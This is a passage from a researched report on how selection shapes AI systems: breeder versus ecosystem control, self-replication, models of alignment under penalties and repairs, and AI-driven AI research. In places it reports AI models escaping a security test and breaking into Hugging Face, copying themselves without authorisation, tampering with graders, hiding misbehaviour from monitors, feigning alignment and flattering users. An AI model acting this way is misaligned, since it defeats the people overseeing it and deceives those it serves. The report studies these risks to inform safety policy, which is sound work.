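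Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than the best human players without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weaker for AI agents, because nothing a chess program learns is useful outside chess. An agent that gets better at finding flaws in software also gets better at finding flaws in the software that confines it. OpenAI's models used that ability in July 2026 when they got out of an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face. Selection for skill need not create a desire to escape, but selection for some skills makes escape easier if something else prompts an attempt.

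### Why partial control can select for escape

Müller and colleagues want control over AI reproduction to be centralised and, in the research centre's words, "absolute and complete". They compare incomplete control to an antibiotic that kills most bacteria but leaves the resistant ones to produce the next generation. Incomplete control of self-copying AI would likewise favour any versions that could get around it.

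Suppose automatic sweeps delete 99% of ordinary unauthorised copies, but only half the copies of a rare variant that hides from them. If both kinds copy themselves equally fast between sweeps, each sweep makes the hidden variant 50 times more common relative to the rest. A variant that began as one copy in 10,000 would be about a fifth of the population after two sweeps and over nine-tenths after three. Real outcomes would depend on how likely detection was and how much a detected lineage lost.

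The argument applies fully only to systems that can already copy themselves and pass on variations. A chatbot that cannot do this does not evolve resistance when its owner switches it off. Partial control is also useful before any system escapes, because it makes a first escape less likely, and a smaller population produces fewer variants that might be resistant. Antibiotics have saved many lives even though bacteria evolved resistance to them.

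A milder version of the problem exists inside AI companies. Boudry argues that developers respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining the model, so deception is a disadvantage for an AI system. OpenAI's decision to replace the model from its September incident, instead of returning it to use, is an example of the selection he describes. But developers can retrain only the models they catch deceiving them, so the models that remain include both honest ones and ones whose deception they missed. Better detection raises the share of honest models, but more retraining with the same detection may not.

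Complete central control would also be hard to achieve for software. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of evolving robots, proposed similar control for robots, which would reproduce only in one or a few centres. These centres could limit the number built each day, test each new robot before release and halt evolution with a kill switch. This is plausible for robots because building one takes a factory, but copying a model takes only a computer with enough memory. Many people already have the weights of openly released models, so central control would come too late for those, and extending it to future models would mean ending open releases.

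It would also give whoever ran the centre a great deal of power. Boudry points out that having many selectors makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one type, much as many breeders produced many kinds of dog. A mistake by a central authority could affect every system it approved. A narrower rule, that no AI system may copy itself without an accountable person's permission, would leave room for many developers, though somebody would still have to enforce it.

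### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry wrote a commentary on the paper for PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, and published longer versions of the argument elsewhere, including *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but argued that Müller and colleagues overstated how close it is. For example, they had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward an ecosystem, but people set its benchmarks and none of its agents reproduced outside the experiment.

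*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2 July 2026) argues that breeding can go wrong even when people remain in control of it. As AI systems become more complex, people can evaluate them only "phenotypically", by what they do rather than how they work. Such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

By the rule of three, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure to be reasonably sure that a model fails no more than once in a million tasks. If its copies carry out a million tasks a day, they could still fail about once a day.

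Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way, selecting dogs for thousands of years by looking at the animals, without knowing any genetics. He grants that this carries some risk. But the comparison leaves out the number of copies. A breeder who notices a rare fault in one dog can stop breeding from it, whereas a model's fault is present in every copy, and a company may be running thousands of copies before anyone sees it. On the other hand, developers can rerun a model in the same situation as often as they like and have begun to examine its internal workings, which dog breeders could not do.

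Müller and colleagues cite two findings about self-copying as evidence of how close the danger is. Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that AI systems could copy themselves without being explicitly prompted. In 2026, Air and colleagues reported that language models could copy themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they reached. Müller and colleagues say that these abilities make a move to an ecosystem setting possible, although evolution did not produce them.

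The findings weaken the claim that AI copying always depends on people, but evolution requires more than copying. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread without producing new variants. To evolve in the wild, an AI would also need to pass on useful changes and keep itself running for many generations. According to The Brighter Side, the April paper acknowledged that known agents could not fully self-replicate and that people still maintained the systems.

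Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Because the possible harms include the collapse of society, they think people should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm, and he blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution. But he accepts that a stricter standard may be right for irreversible catastrophes.

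He expects that if AI went feral, the result would be a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and he thinks obedient AI systems could hunt down the feral ones. Müller and colleagues offer cyanobacteria as a counterexample. Photosynthesis by these microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. The comparison with parasites would fit less well if AI systems no longer depended on people to supply electricity and repair machines.

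The two sides agree much more on policy than on forecasts. Boudry supports the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He thinks it plausible that some will eventually escape, by accident or because someone wants them to, and that they would be very hard to eradicate.

### From a distinction to a threshold

A ban or a licence requires some way to tell which systems it covers. A week after the exchange, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argued that regulators could not use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turned it into measurable thresholds. They proposed an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers the whole system around a model, including its memory and tools. It would look for five properties:

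- the system can replicate or start new instances by itself;
- prompts, memories, tools, code or other components persist and pass to later instances;
- something produces variation, such as self-modification, further training or merging;
- rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, sales or survival favour some variants over others;
- the system has access to an outside environment, for example through a web browser or cloud computing.

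A deployment can become an evolving system without anyone intending it. Suppose a company uses AI agents for customer service. Each agent writes notes on what worked, and new agents start with the notes of the most successful ones. Software adds agents when demand rises and retires those with low customer ratings. The model's weights never change, but the notes are copied, varied and selected. If customers give high ratings to agents that promise refunds, notes that recommend promising refunds will spread, whether or not the company can afford the refunds.

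Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, which show where each prompt, memory, tool and model merge came from. In the refund case, these records would let the company find the original note and remove it from every agent that inherited it. They also propose conditions for release. Agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and each variant would need a signature that its developer could revoke. Developers would have to test before release that shutdown works, including in unfamiliar situations.

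The five properties measure whether a system can evolve, not whether people control its evolution. The Darwin Gödel Machine automatically creates new agents that inherit and modify code, and selects among them using a benchmark. It would therefore have at least four of the properties, although it is a clear case of breeding. The conditions for release come closer to testing control. Most are yes-or-no requirements, and Rana and Singh do not say how much variation or inheritance should trigger them, so regulators would still have to set the thresholds.

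### Signs of a move to an ecosystem

*Embodied artificial evolution*, a 2012 paper about evolving physical machines, contrasts ordinary evolutionary computing, where a central program determines what reproduces and what survives, with systems in which the individuals determine when and with which others they mate. In the customer service example, the company is a breeder as long as its own software starts every agent. If agents can rent a server and start other agents, reproduction no longer includes a step at which a person can refuse.

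An operator could test for this in three ways. The first is to withdraw a variant and check a week later whether any copies are still running. The second is to compare the number of approved instances with evidence the agents do not control, such as computing bills. If the records list 400 agents and the bills are high enough for 430, someone should find out what the other 30 are. The third is to ask which traits are becoming more common and whether anybody would have approved them. The spread of refund promises would be an early warning even if the company could still account for every agent.

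These signs need not appear together. A company could keep complete control over a model's weights while users freely exchange prompts and agent templates built on it. The weights would then be in a breeder setting and the templates in something closer to an ecosystem. The company can also regain control, for instance by blocking a template that has spread. The hardest change to reverse would be the shift to copies that keep running after their developer withdraws permission.

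The tests are also most reliable before they are urgently needed. Agents that can hide copies would pass a test that simply counts them, and an operator who had never practised withdrawing a variant might find out only in an emergency that the withdrawal process does not work.

### Whether the market counts as participation

Most people who influence the spread of AI do so as customers. Boudry treats a market with many users as a form of breeding with many breeders. Medieval farmers had no central plan for their crops, but their thousands of separate decisions, often unconscious, still produced domesticated varieties. In his view, even harmful products reflect human purposes, as when a company designs AI to be addictive, much as tobacco companies did with cigarettes.

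Müller and colleagues argue that the selection of AI systems resembles ecology more than breeding. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they describe selection at several stages. A developer may select for docility, but platforms then favour systems that hold users' attention or get past filters, and attackers favour systems with offensive ability. These later stages can bring back traits that the developer removed.

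Both descriptions can be true of the same market. Darwin called the middle ground "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Suppose users return slightly more often to a chatbot that agrees with them, and its developer builds each new version from the one that kept the most users. After several versions, the chatbot flatters everyone, although the users were only choosing pleasant conversations and the developer was only choosing a popular product. Boudry describes current AI as sycophantic and attributes this to pressure from companies, regulators and consumers.

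Users do fairly well on one of the four tests of meaningful participation, because they usually have enough time to decide. They can try a product for weeks and leave whenever they want. But they can judge only the answers they see, so they have little information about rare failures or how the model behaves with other people. They have authority over their own subscription but not over what the developer builds next. If a product has ten million users, one of them leaving doesn't change the result.

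A single vote rarely changes the result of a national election either, but voters know that they are deciding something together, the ballot states the options, and someone has to carry out the result. A customer who picks a chatbot is not asked which AI systems there should be more of. People harmed by a system they do not use, such as the victims of a fraud it helped with, have no say. Customers' choices influence selection, sometimes strongly, but by these tests they are not meaningful participation in the overall result.

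Other institutions can supply the information and enforcement that customers lack. Passengers can't inspect an aircraft, but investigators publish the causes of crashes, regulators ground unsafe models, and courts make airlines pay compensation. Boudry and Friederich mention that Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of legal settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed failures in its security. For AI, the equivalents would be published incident reports, independent tests and liability for harm to outsiders. None of these would help if the customers were no longer people. If companies let AI agents decide which models to buy and run, the demand that shapes the next generation of models could come largely from AI.

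## A model of human control over AI reproduction

While AI systems still need people to supply computers, money and repairs, people have some influence over which systems multiply. In 1863, the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) turns Butler's idea into a mathematical model. In the model, dependence alone does not favour AI that helps people. People also have to direct their support to the systems that help them, and that support could fail in several ways.

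### Instances, shocks and repairs

The individuals in the model are AI instances. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model, so a large system counts as several instances. Instances from the same family of AI models form a lineage.

In each AI generation, which is a cycle of training and deployment, an instance earns resources, such as revenue, that are used to create new instances. A self-directed instance spends all of its resources on making more copies. An aligned instance spends a fraction $c$ of them on a service to people, such as public health work or maintaining infrastructure. Each lineage has an aligned share $f$, Lo and Zhao's term for the fixed probability that an instance in the lineage takes the aligned action. In a large lineage with an aligned share of 0.3, about 30% of the instances are helping people at any time.

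Each generation also has a probability $p$ of a shock that hits every instance at once, such as a failure of shared infrastructure, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. After a shock, instances continue only if they are restored. People restore an aligned instance with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$. The targeting accuracy $s$ is 1 if people never make a mistake and 0.5 if they choose at random which instances to restore. A lineage may also be able to restore itself to some extent.

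The table gives the average number of instances that each instance leaves to the next generation. Here $m$ is the number that a self-directed instance normally pays for, $h_H$ is what an instance gains when people restore it, and $h_A$ is what it can restore without help.

| Action | After a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | $s h_H + h_A$ | $m(1-c)$ |
| Self-directed | $(1-s)h_H + h_A$ | $m$ |

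A human generation contains $M$ AI generations. If an AI generation takes between three months and a year and a human generation takes 25 to 30 years, $M$ is between 25 and 120.

### Alignment as insurance

Butler's argument has a gap, because if aligned AI makes people healthier and better organised, they can support more AI of every kind, including lineages that contributed nothing. Those lineages grow faster because they get the benefit without the burden of helping people. In Lo and Zhao's first theorem, the favoured aligned share is therefore zero when people help AI at random, however much AI depends on people.

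Human help targeted at aligned instances can make alignment worthwhile as insurance. An aligned instance makes fewer copies in normal times but is more likely to survive a shock. A lineage's long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of its growth factor in each generation, so one disastrous generation can outweigh many good ones.

Suppose that $p$ is 0.05 and $c$ is 0.10, that people target perfectly, and that no lineage can restore itself. A fully self-directed lineage grows fastest in normal generations but disappears at the first shock, which comes after 20 generations on average. A fully aligned lineage survives but loses 10% of its growth in every normal generation. A half-aligned lineage loses only 5%, and people restore half of it after a shock. Over 20 generations with one shock, it ends up about 40% larger than a fully aligned lineage that started at the same size.

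Half is in fact the best share. The parts of the average log growth that depend on $f$ are $p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-cf)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $f = p/c$, which is $0.05/0.10 = 0.5$. When targeting is imperfect ($s$ is between 0.5 and 1) or lineages can restore themselves, the favoured share is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\frac{1-s}{2s-1} - (1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{2s-1}$$

or the nearest limit if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. The second term is for help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the third is for lineages that can restore themselves. Both make it less valuable to earn people's help.

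In the example, targeting mistakes greatly reduce the favoured share of alignment, from 50% to 38% when accuracy is 0.9 and to 18% when it is 0.8. Below about 0.74, the share is zero. Even with perfect targeting, alignment disappears once lineages can restore themselves about 53% as well as people can restore them. When the two problems combine, the share falls further, to 14% with an accuracy of 0.9 and self-restoration at a fifth of human capacity.

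People can do better by also rewarding aligned instances in normal generations. If targeting is perfect and the reward makes up for what an instance loses by being aligned, full alignment is the fastest-growing behaviour, even when shocks are rare. In the example, this takes a reward of 10% of an instance's normal resources, or 12.5% if targeting accuracy is 0.9.

The insurance argument depends on instances of a lineage acting independently, so that some are aligned while others are not. Lo and Zhao consider the opposite extreme, in which all instances do the same thing in each generation. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. In the example with perfect targeting, full alignment is best only if self-restoration is below about 16% of human capacity. Copies of one model that respond alike to the same situation may be closer to this extreme than to independence.

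### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage can put resources into its own recovery, for example by keeping backups that it can restart by itself. Lo and Zhao compare how much recovery a lineage gets per unit of resources from helping people and from self-restoration. Once self-restoration gives more, selection favours switching to it completely, so alignment drops abruptly to zero.

Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology. If the total amount of human help is fixed, doubling the AI population halves the help available per instance. In the example, if targeting is perfect and self-restoration starts at a tenth of human capacity, the favoured aligned share is about 40%. It falls to 31% when the AI population doubles, to 12% after a second doubling, and to zero after a third. If the population can keep growing without human help, alignment does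 not return.

People may also stop targeting, because finding out which systems behave well takes effort and people who make no effort can share the benefits. Lo and Zhao treat careful targeting as a heritable human habit, and find that selection eliminates it if everyone benefits equally. If those who target get some extra benefit, the habit can spread, but only once enough people have it. In the example, if those who target never make mistakes and everyone else helps at random, at least 49% of people must target before selection favours any alignment.

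Even accurate targeting helps only if people reward the behaviour they want. If they reward something else, the population adapts to that, as in the wrong-target case Lo and Zhao analysed in their paper on adaptation.

### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

This report has so far covered only repairs and rewards as ways for people to influence AI. People can currently also refuse to deploy, fund or copy a system. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty $\pi$, the share of its offspring that an instance loses when evaluators judge it to be self-directed. They leave out shocks and rewards to isolate the effect of the penalty.

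With perfect evaluation and no way to cheat, any penalty larger than the cost of alignment would be enough. But evaluators make mistakes with probability $\epsilon$, and lineages have more than two options. Lo and Zhao compare four types, each with its growth relative to $m$:

- A self-directed type ignores the rules and loses copies whenever evaluators catch it: $1-(1-\epsilon)\pi$.
- A compliant type is genuinely aligned, but evaluators sometimes penalise it by mistake: $(1-c)(1-\epsilon\pi)$.
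- A display type is self-directed but pays a cost $c_D$ to look aligned: $1-c_D$.
- An escape type pays a cost $c_E$ to copy itself where people have no control: $1-c_E$.

In the paper's example, alignment costs 0.10, display costs 0.15 and escape costs 0.20, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. The table gives each type's growth as a percentage of $m$.

| Penalty | Fastest-growing type | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
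|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Self-directed | 91% | 89.1% | 85% | 80% |
| 0.3 | Compliant | 73% | 87.3% | 85% | 80% |
| 0.9 | Display | 19% | 81.9% | 85% | 80% |

Compliance grows fastest only for penalties between about 0.123 and 0.556. Below this range, the penalty costs a self-directed system less than alignment would. Above it, a mistaken penalty does so much damage to compliant systems that it becomes better to pay for a reliable appearance of alignment. The limits are

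$$\pi_L = \frac{c}{1-2\epsilon+c\epsilon}, \qquad \pi_U = \frac{\min(c_D, c_E)-c}{\epsilon(1-c)}$$

More accurate evaluation widens the range of penalties that work at both ends. If evaluators are wrong 5% of the time, the upper limit rises above 1, the largest possible penalty, so no penalty is too strong. If they are wrong 20% of the time, only penalties between about 0.16 and 0.28 work, and if they are wrong more than about 27% of the time, none do. No penalty works if looking aligned is easier than being aligned. A regulator may therefore gain more from better tests than from harsher penalties.

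The upper limit also depends on the assumption that display types never receive a penalty, while compliant types receive one by mistake 10% of the time. This seems too generous to cheats, although a system selected for passing a test may pass it more reliably than an honest one, as agent 114 did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. If evaluators penalised both types equally often, compliance would outgrow display at any penalty, because compliance reduces growth less.

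Lo and Zhao cite two real cases of this kind. In the first, models hid their misbehaviour when researchers penalised it in the models' visible reasoning. In the second, roughly 1,200 agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with their grader.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. In his model, AI systems design their own successors, and people decide only how much computing power each program's successors get. Suppose genuine capability and skill at deceiving evaluators each add to that amount independently. If fitness has an upper limit and every program has some minimum chance of producing a copy that keeps copying itself unchanged, both traits approach their maximum levels.

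Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for deceiving people. Programs could still exploit the tests, as the tick-box program did without deceiving anyone. People would also set the criterion instead of judging candidates.

### After people lose control of copying

Lo and Zhao define decoupling as the point at which AI copying stops depending on human permission and a breeder setting gives way to something like an ecosystem. The penalties then end, but people may still provide repairs and rewards. Selection moves the population toward the aligned share that this remaining support favours, if some lineage already has that share. Control before decoupling affects only where the population starts.

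If display types came to dominate under strong penalties, the population would look aligned until the penalties ended, when people would discover that it was not. No system would need to plan this or change its goals, because the types that grew fastest under the penalties would have been self-directed all along.

Genuine alignment can disappear too. If people help at random after decoupling, an aligned lineage still pays its costs but gets nothing extra in return. Over one human generation, the expected change in the logarithm of its size, relative to a fully self-directed lineage, is

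$$(1-p)\,M\log(1-fc)$$

If $c$ is 0.05, $M$ is 50 and shocks are rare, a fully aligned lineage shrinks to about $0.95^{50} \approx 7.7\%$ of its relative size in one human generation. With 25 AI generations it would keep about 28%, and with 120 only about 0.2%. People satisfied with the AI systems of their youth could therefore encounter very different ones in middle age.

This makes it important to have targeted support in place before control ends. If people started targeting one human generation late, the aligned lineage in the example would first have to make up a thirteenfold loss. At a growth advantage of 2% per AI generation, that would take about 130 AI generations, or more than two and a half human generations.

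### Why the change can be much slower

In an appendix, Lo and Zhao simulate a population after decoupling and find a much slower decline. They start with 101 equally common types, whose aligned shares range from 0 to 1. For 40 AI generations, people penalise self-directed behaviour and reward the instances they favour. Then the penalties and rewards end, but people continue to target their repairs. Each human generation spans 50 AI generations. In all three cases, the aligned share averages at least 0.87 over the first human generation after decoupling, although the long-run shares are 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38. The median time to come within 0.05 of the long-run share ranges from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations.

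The difference arises mainly because help stays targeted. Aligned instances still do better after shocks, which offsets part of their disadvantage, so the less aligned types gain on them slowly. The earlier control has also left the strongly self-directed types very rare, so they need time to catch up even if they grow faster. The two results also measure different things, since the figure of 0.077 compares a fully aligned lineage with a fully self-directed one, while the simulations track the average behaviour of the whole population.

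Lo and Zhao give a lower limit for how long the favoured type takes to catch up with another type. If it starts at a fraction $z$ of the other type's size and has a growth-rate advantage of $\Delta$, it needs at least $\log(1/z)/\Delta$ AI generations on average. In the insurance example with perfect targeting, a half-aligned lineage has an advantage of about 0.017 over a fully aligned one. If it starts at a hundredth of that lineage's size, it needs at least 276 AI generations on average, which is more than five human generations when $M$ is 50.

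A slow change gives people more time to respond but also makes the early evidence misleading. In all three simulations, the population is mostly aligned one human generation after decoupling. Yet in one of them, the aligned share eventually falls to 0.20, below the 0.33 that Lo and Zhao use in that simulation as the minimum for human survival.

### How faster AI generations can preserve control

Faster AI generations can also help people keep control, because they may make AI failures more frequent on a human timescale. In another appendix, Lo and Zhao model people choosing between relying on AI and maintaining abilities that do not depend on it. Staying independent reduces a person's number of offspring by a fraction $c_H$ in normal times, but if AI fails, only independent people have offspring.

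This is the same insurance problem, with people in place of the AI lineage. If the probability of a failure per human generation is $p_H$, selection favours an independent share of $p_H/c_H$, up to a maximum of 1. The penalty people can impose on AI is proportional to this share, because they need independent abilities to evaluate or restrict AI.

If each AI generation has a probability $p_F$ of such a failure, the probability of at least one failure in a human generation is $1-(1-p_F)^M$, which rises with $M$. In Lo and Zhao's example, independence costs 0.3, alignment costs 0.2 and the largest possible penalty is 0.5. Assuming perfect evaluation and no display or escape types, at least 40% of people must be independent for the penalty to make compliance worthwhile. With a 1% chance of failure per AI generation, reaching that share requires at least 13 AI generations per human generation.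 With a 0.2% chance, it requires at least 64, so each AI generation could last at most about five months.

The table compares the two effects of speed, using the 0.2% failure rate and the earlier example of untargeted help.

| AI generations per human generation | Favoured independent share while people have control | Relative size an aligned lineage keeps one human generation after losing it |
|---|---|---|
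| 25 | 16% | 28% |
| 50 | 32% | 7.7% |
| 120 | 71% | 0.2% |

Fast AI generations may help people keep control, but they also make losing control more damaging if help is untargeted after the loss. These effects apply at different times, so they do not simply cancel out.

Both results assume that the risks and costs per AI generation stay the same as generations get shorter, which may be wrong. If a developer releases models twice as often but makes half as many changes each time, the chance of a serious failure per release could also halve. People would then experience about as many failures as before, and the faster schedule would not increase their independence.

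The human side of the argument is also slow and extreme, because it relies on people who depend on AI having no offspring in a generation when AI fails. The idea is more plausible for organisations. A hospital or company that cannot work without AI could close after one long outage, while a competitor that had kept its manual skills survived. But the incentive to keep those skills comes from AI failures, so more reliable AI would weaken it, much as reliable automation eroded the skills of the plant operators Bainbridge described. Lo and Zhao suggest that institutions may have to preserve more independence from AI than individuals would choose.

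### If behaviour can change

In the model, each lineage inherits a fixed probability of helping people, and only selection can change the mix of lineages. In practice, developers also retrain their systems, and the systems may learn from use. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study agents that learn from experience when to finish a task and when to obey a rule instead.

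The agent keeps a count of which action its environment has rewarded in each situation. Suppose it has met a situation 1,000 times among people who always rewarded obeying the rule, and developers then train it in an environment that rewards only finishing the task. The agent needs another 1,000 exposures before it breaks the rule at least half the time, but an evaluator who checks one decision per exposure will probably have seen a violation after 37. If 1,000 copies are running and someone checks them all, the chance of at least one violation at the first exposure is about 63%.

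Memory makes a large difference. If the agent instead moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new outcome, task-only training reverses its behaviour within seven exposures, however long it spent among people. Brennan and colleagues found a similar difference in small neural networks that learned to predict which action would earn a reward. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after 21 task-only exposures per situation. Networks that trained only on the newest observation broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four exposures per situation.

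Learned conduct can therefore resist selection for a while, but it can also disappear much faster than a population of fixed types would change. Because human preferences also change, Brennan and colleagues recommend that agents continue learning from people after deployment. They also want the people whose preferences the agents should follow to keep deciding which instances to copy. These results come from simple learners and small networks, and Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether language models behave the same way.

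Harris assumes weaker inheritance still, since an AI that designs its successor may produce something with little in common with itself. In his model, even average fitness need not rise over time unless some programs preserve what earlier ones achieved. The steady approach to a favoured share in Lo and Zhao's model therefore depends on behaviour passing reliably from one generation to the next.

### Whether people survive

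Lo and Zhao's results about human survival depend on a very simple account of population growth, in which the human population grows at a constant rate without AI. Aligned activity raises that rate, self-directed activity lowers it, and both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. The account includes no economy and no explanation of how AI would affect births and deaths.

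Under these assumptions, people need an aligned share of more than half if self-directed activity does as much harm as aligned activity does good and AI's influence can grow without limit. If the aligned share stays below half and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population declines toward zero. An AI population that depends on people for repairs is less dangerous. As people become fewer, shocks shrink the AI population, its harmful influence fades, and people can recover.

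When lineages can restore themselves, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting point but different random shocks. In these simulations, a larger human population could provide more help per instance. In 52% of them, the aligned share reached the level needed for human survival within ten human generations. In one of these runs, five shocks in the first human generation slowed AI growth long enough for the human population to grow, and the incentive to align grew with it. In another run, only one shock occurred in that time, and the human population began to decline.

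### Numbers that nobody has measured

Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the parameters are hard to estimate. In particular, there is no record of the shocks they describe, in which every AI instance disappears unless someone restores it. After an outage today, developers can usually reload a model from stored weights, and they have commercial reasons to do so whether or not the model has behaved well.

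The paper tested how much the parameters matter by drawing 400,000 random combinations from wide ranges. With no self-restoration, no rewards, shock probabilities between 0.1% and 5%, and alignment costs between 2% and 50%, selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in only 2.4% of the combinations. Adding a reward of 20% of an instance's normal resources raised this to 36.4%. Combining more frequent shocks, lower alignment costs, more accurate targeting and a lower required share raised it to 99.7%. These percentages depend almost entirely on the chosen ranges, so they are not probabilities of survival.

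The model also leaves out much of what currently determines which AI systems spread. Companies choose which systems to train and sell, governments can restrict them, and a capable system might anticipate selection and act accordingly. Lo and Zhao define alignment by what a system does and how this affects reproduction, so the model cannot show whether a helpful system has good aims or would stay helpful in a new situation.

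The directions of the effects are more credible than the numbers. It makes sense that support given equally to every system gives none of them a reason to help, and that evaluation errors limit what penalties can achieve. Evaluation error is one of the few parameters developers could start measuring now, by testing evaluators on a mix of systems whose behaviour the developers already know. The mix would need to include systems that researchers had trained to look aligned, because the upper limit on penalties depends on how often those systems pass.

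## When AI does the research that produces the next AI

Before a lineage of AI systems can compete for copies, developers have to build it, which they do through another selection process. They try many research ideas and training methods, keep the ones that work, and use them to train the next model, so whatever they keep can affect every later system. AI agents now do much of this work. People still make the main choices, partly because AI is worse at making them, though AI may catch up.

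### Who makes each decision

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, describes a division of work in which people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of activity, using a classification from the research group Epoch AI.

| Decision | Who makes it | What AI contributes |
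|---|---|---|
| Which question to study | People | Very little high-level planning |
| How to run the experiment | Researchers and agents together | Code, troubleshooting, and monitoring of runs |
| What the result means | People judge which results to pursue | Some of the analysis |
| What to keep for the next model | People | Many of the candidates, and evidence about them |
| Whether to scale up, pause or release | People | Test results and alarms, and an automatic stop in some cases |

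OpenAI measured each activity by the amount of text the agents produced, which is a poor guide to influence. A plan that commits a team to a month of work may be a hundred times shorter than the code that carries it out. Agents can also influence choices that people formally make, by deciding which results to report.

People still steer much of the work. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. But the amount of work agents do is growing quickly. Until June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours than its research staff. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, so even if researchers had spent all their time watching, each would have had to follow about three agents at once.

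Researchers also ask one another for help less often. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI says this saves time, and it does, but the meetings may also have let experienced staff find out what others were running.

### What agents do well and badly

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November sequel, estimates that in October agents completed without help 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of tasks writing inference code, which runs a model after training. OpenAI concluded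 that "humans are still central to AI development".

Monitoring a training run is also a form of oversight. If researchers hand over the tasks that agents do best, they will hand over monitoring early and will then learn about many problems only from an agent's report.

The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that length, half the attempts fail, and a reviewer who redid one task to check the answer would need more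 than three working days.

Models do worse on tasks where a program can't check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

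People currently choose the research questions and judge the results, which are the parts that AI does worst. This is a practical reason to keep people in those roles, but it will weaken if AI judgement improves.

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's research work probably accounts for most of the increase.

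Outsiders cannot check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

### A research agent that rewrites itself

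Most of these agents work on other systems, but Lo and Zhao describe an AI research agent, AIDE², that repeatedly modifies its own code and evaluates the results. Srikanth and colleagues developed it in 2026. It is the same kind of system as the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose candidates are coding agents.

This is an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved version makes further improvements. Research agents are especially well suited to it. Research consists of proposing and testing changes, so a version that gets better at research in general may also get better at producing its successor. An agent's faults can carry over too. If it tends to interpret ambiguous results favourably and helps to evaluate its successors, it may prefer successors with the same tendency. Lo and Zhao warn that evaluation errors may persist across generations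 in this way.

The idea that people might lose control of such a process predates the technology. Lo and Zhao cite a 1991 essay in which Farmer and Belin argued that control over the evolution of artificial organisms could pass from people to the organisms themselves. Farmer and Belin expected evolution to then become far faster, because the organisms would pass on what they had learned and design their innovations instead of relying on random variation.

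When an agent rewrites its own code, people still choose the direction of its development as long as they write the evaluation, the agent cannot change it, and a person decides whether to use the winning version.

### How longer tasks turn work into direction

People can hand over work and still control it. Programmers stopped writing most machine instructions by hand decades ago, when they began using languages that a compiler translates. They can now write far more complex software that still behaves roughly as intended. On this view, a researcher who directs agents likewise works at a higher level of abstraction.

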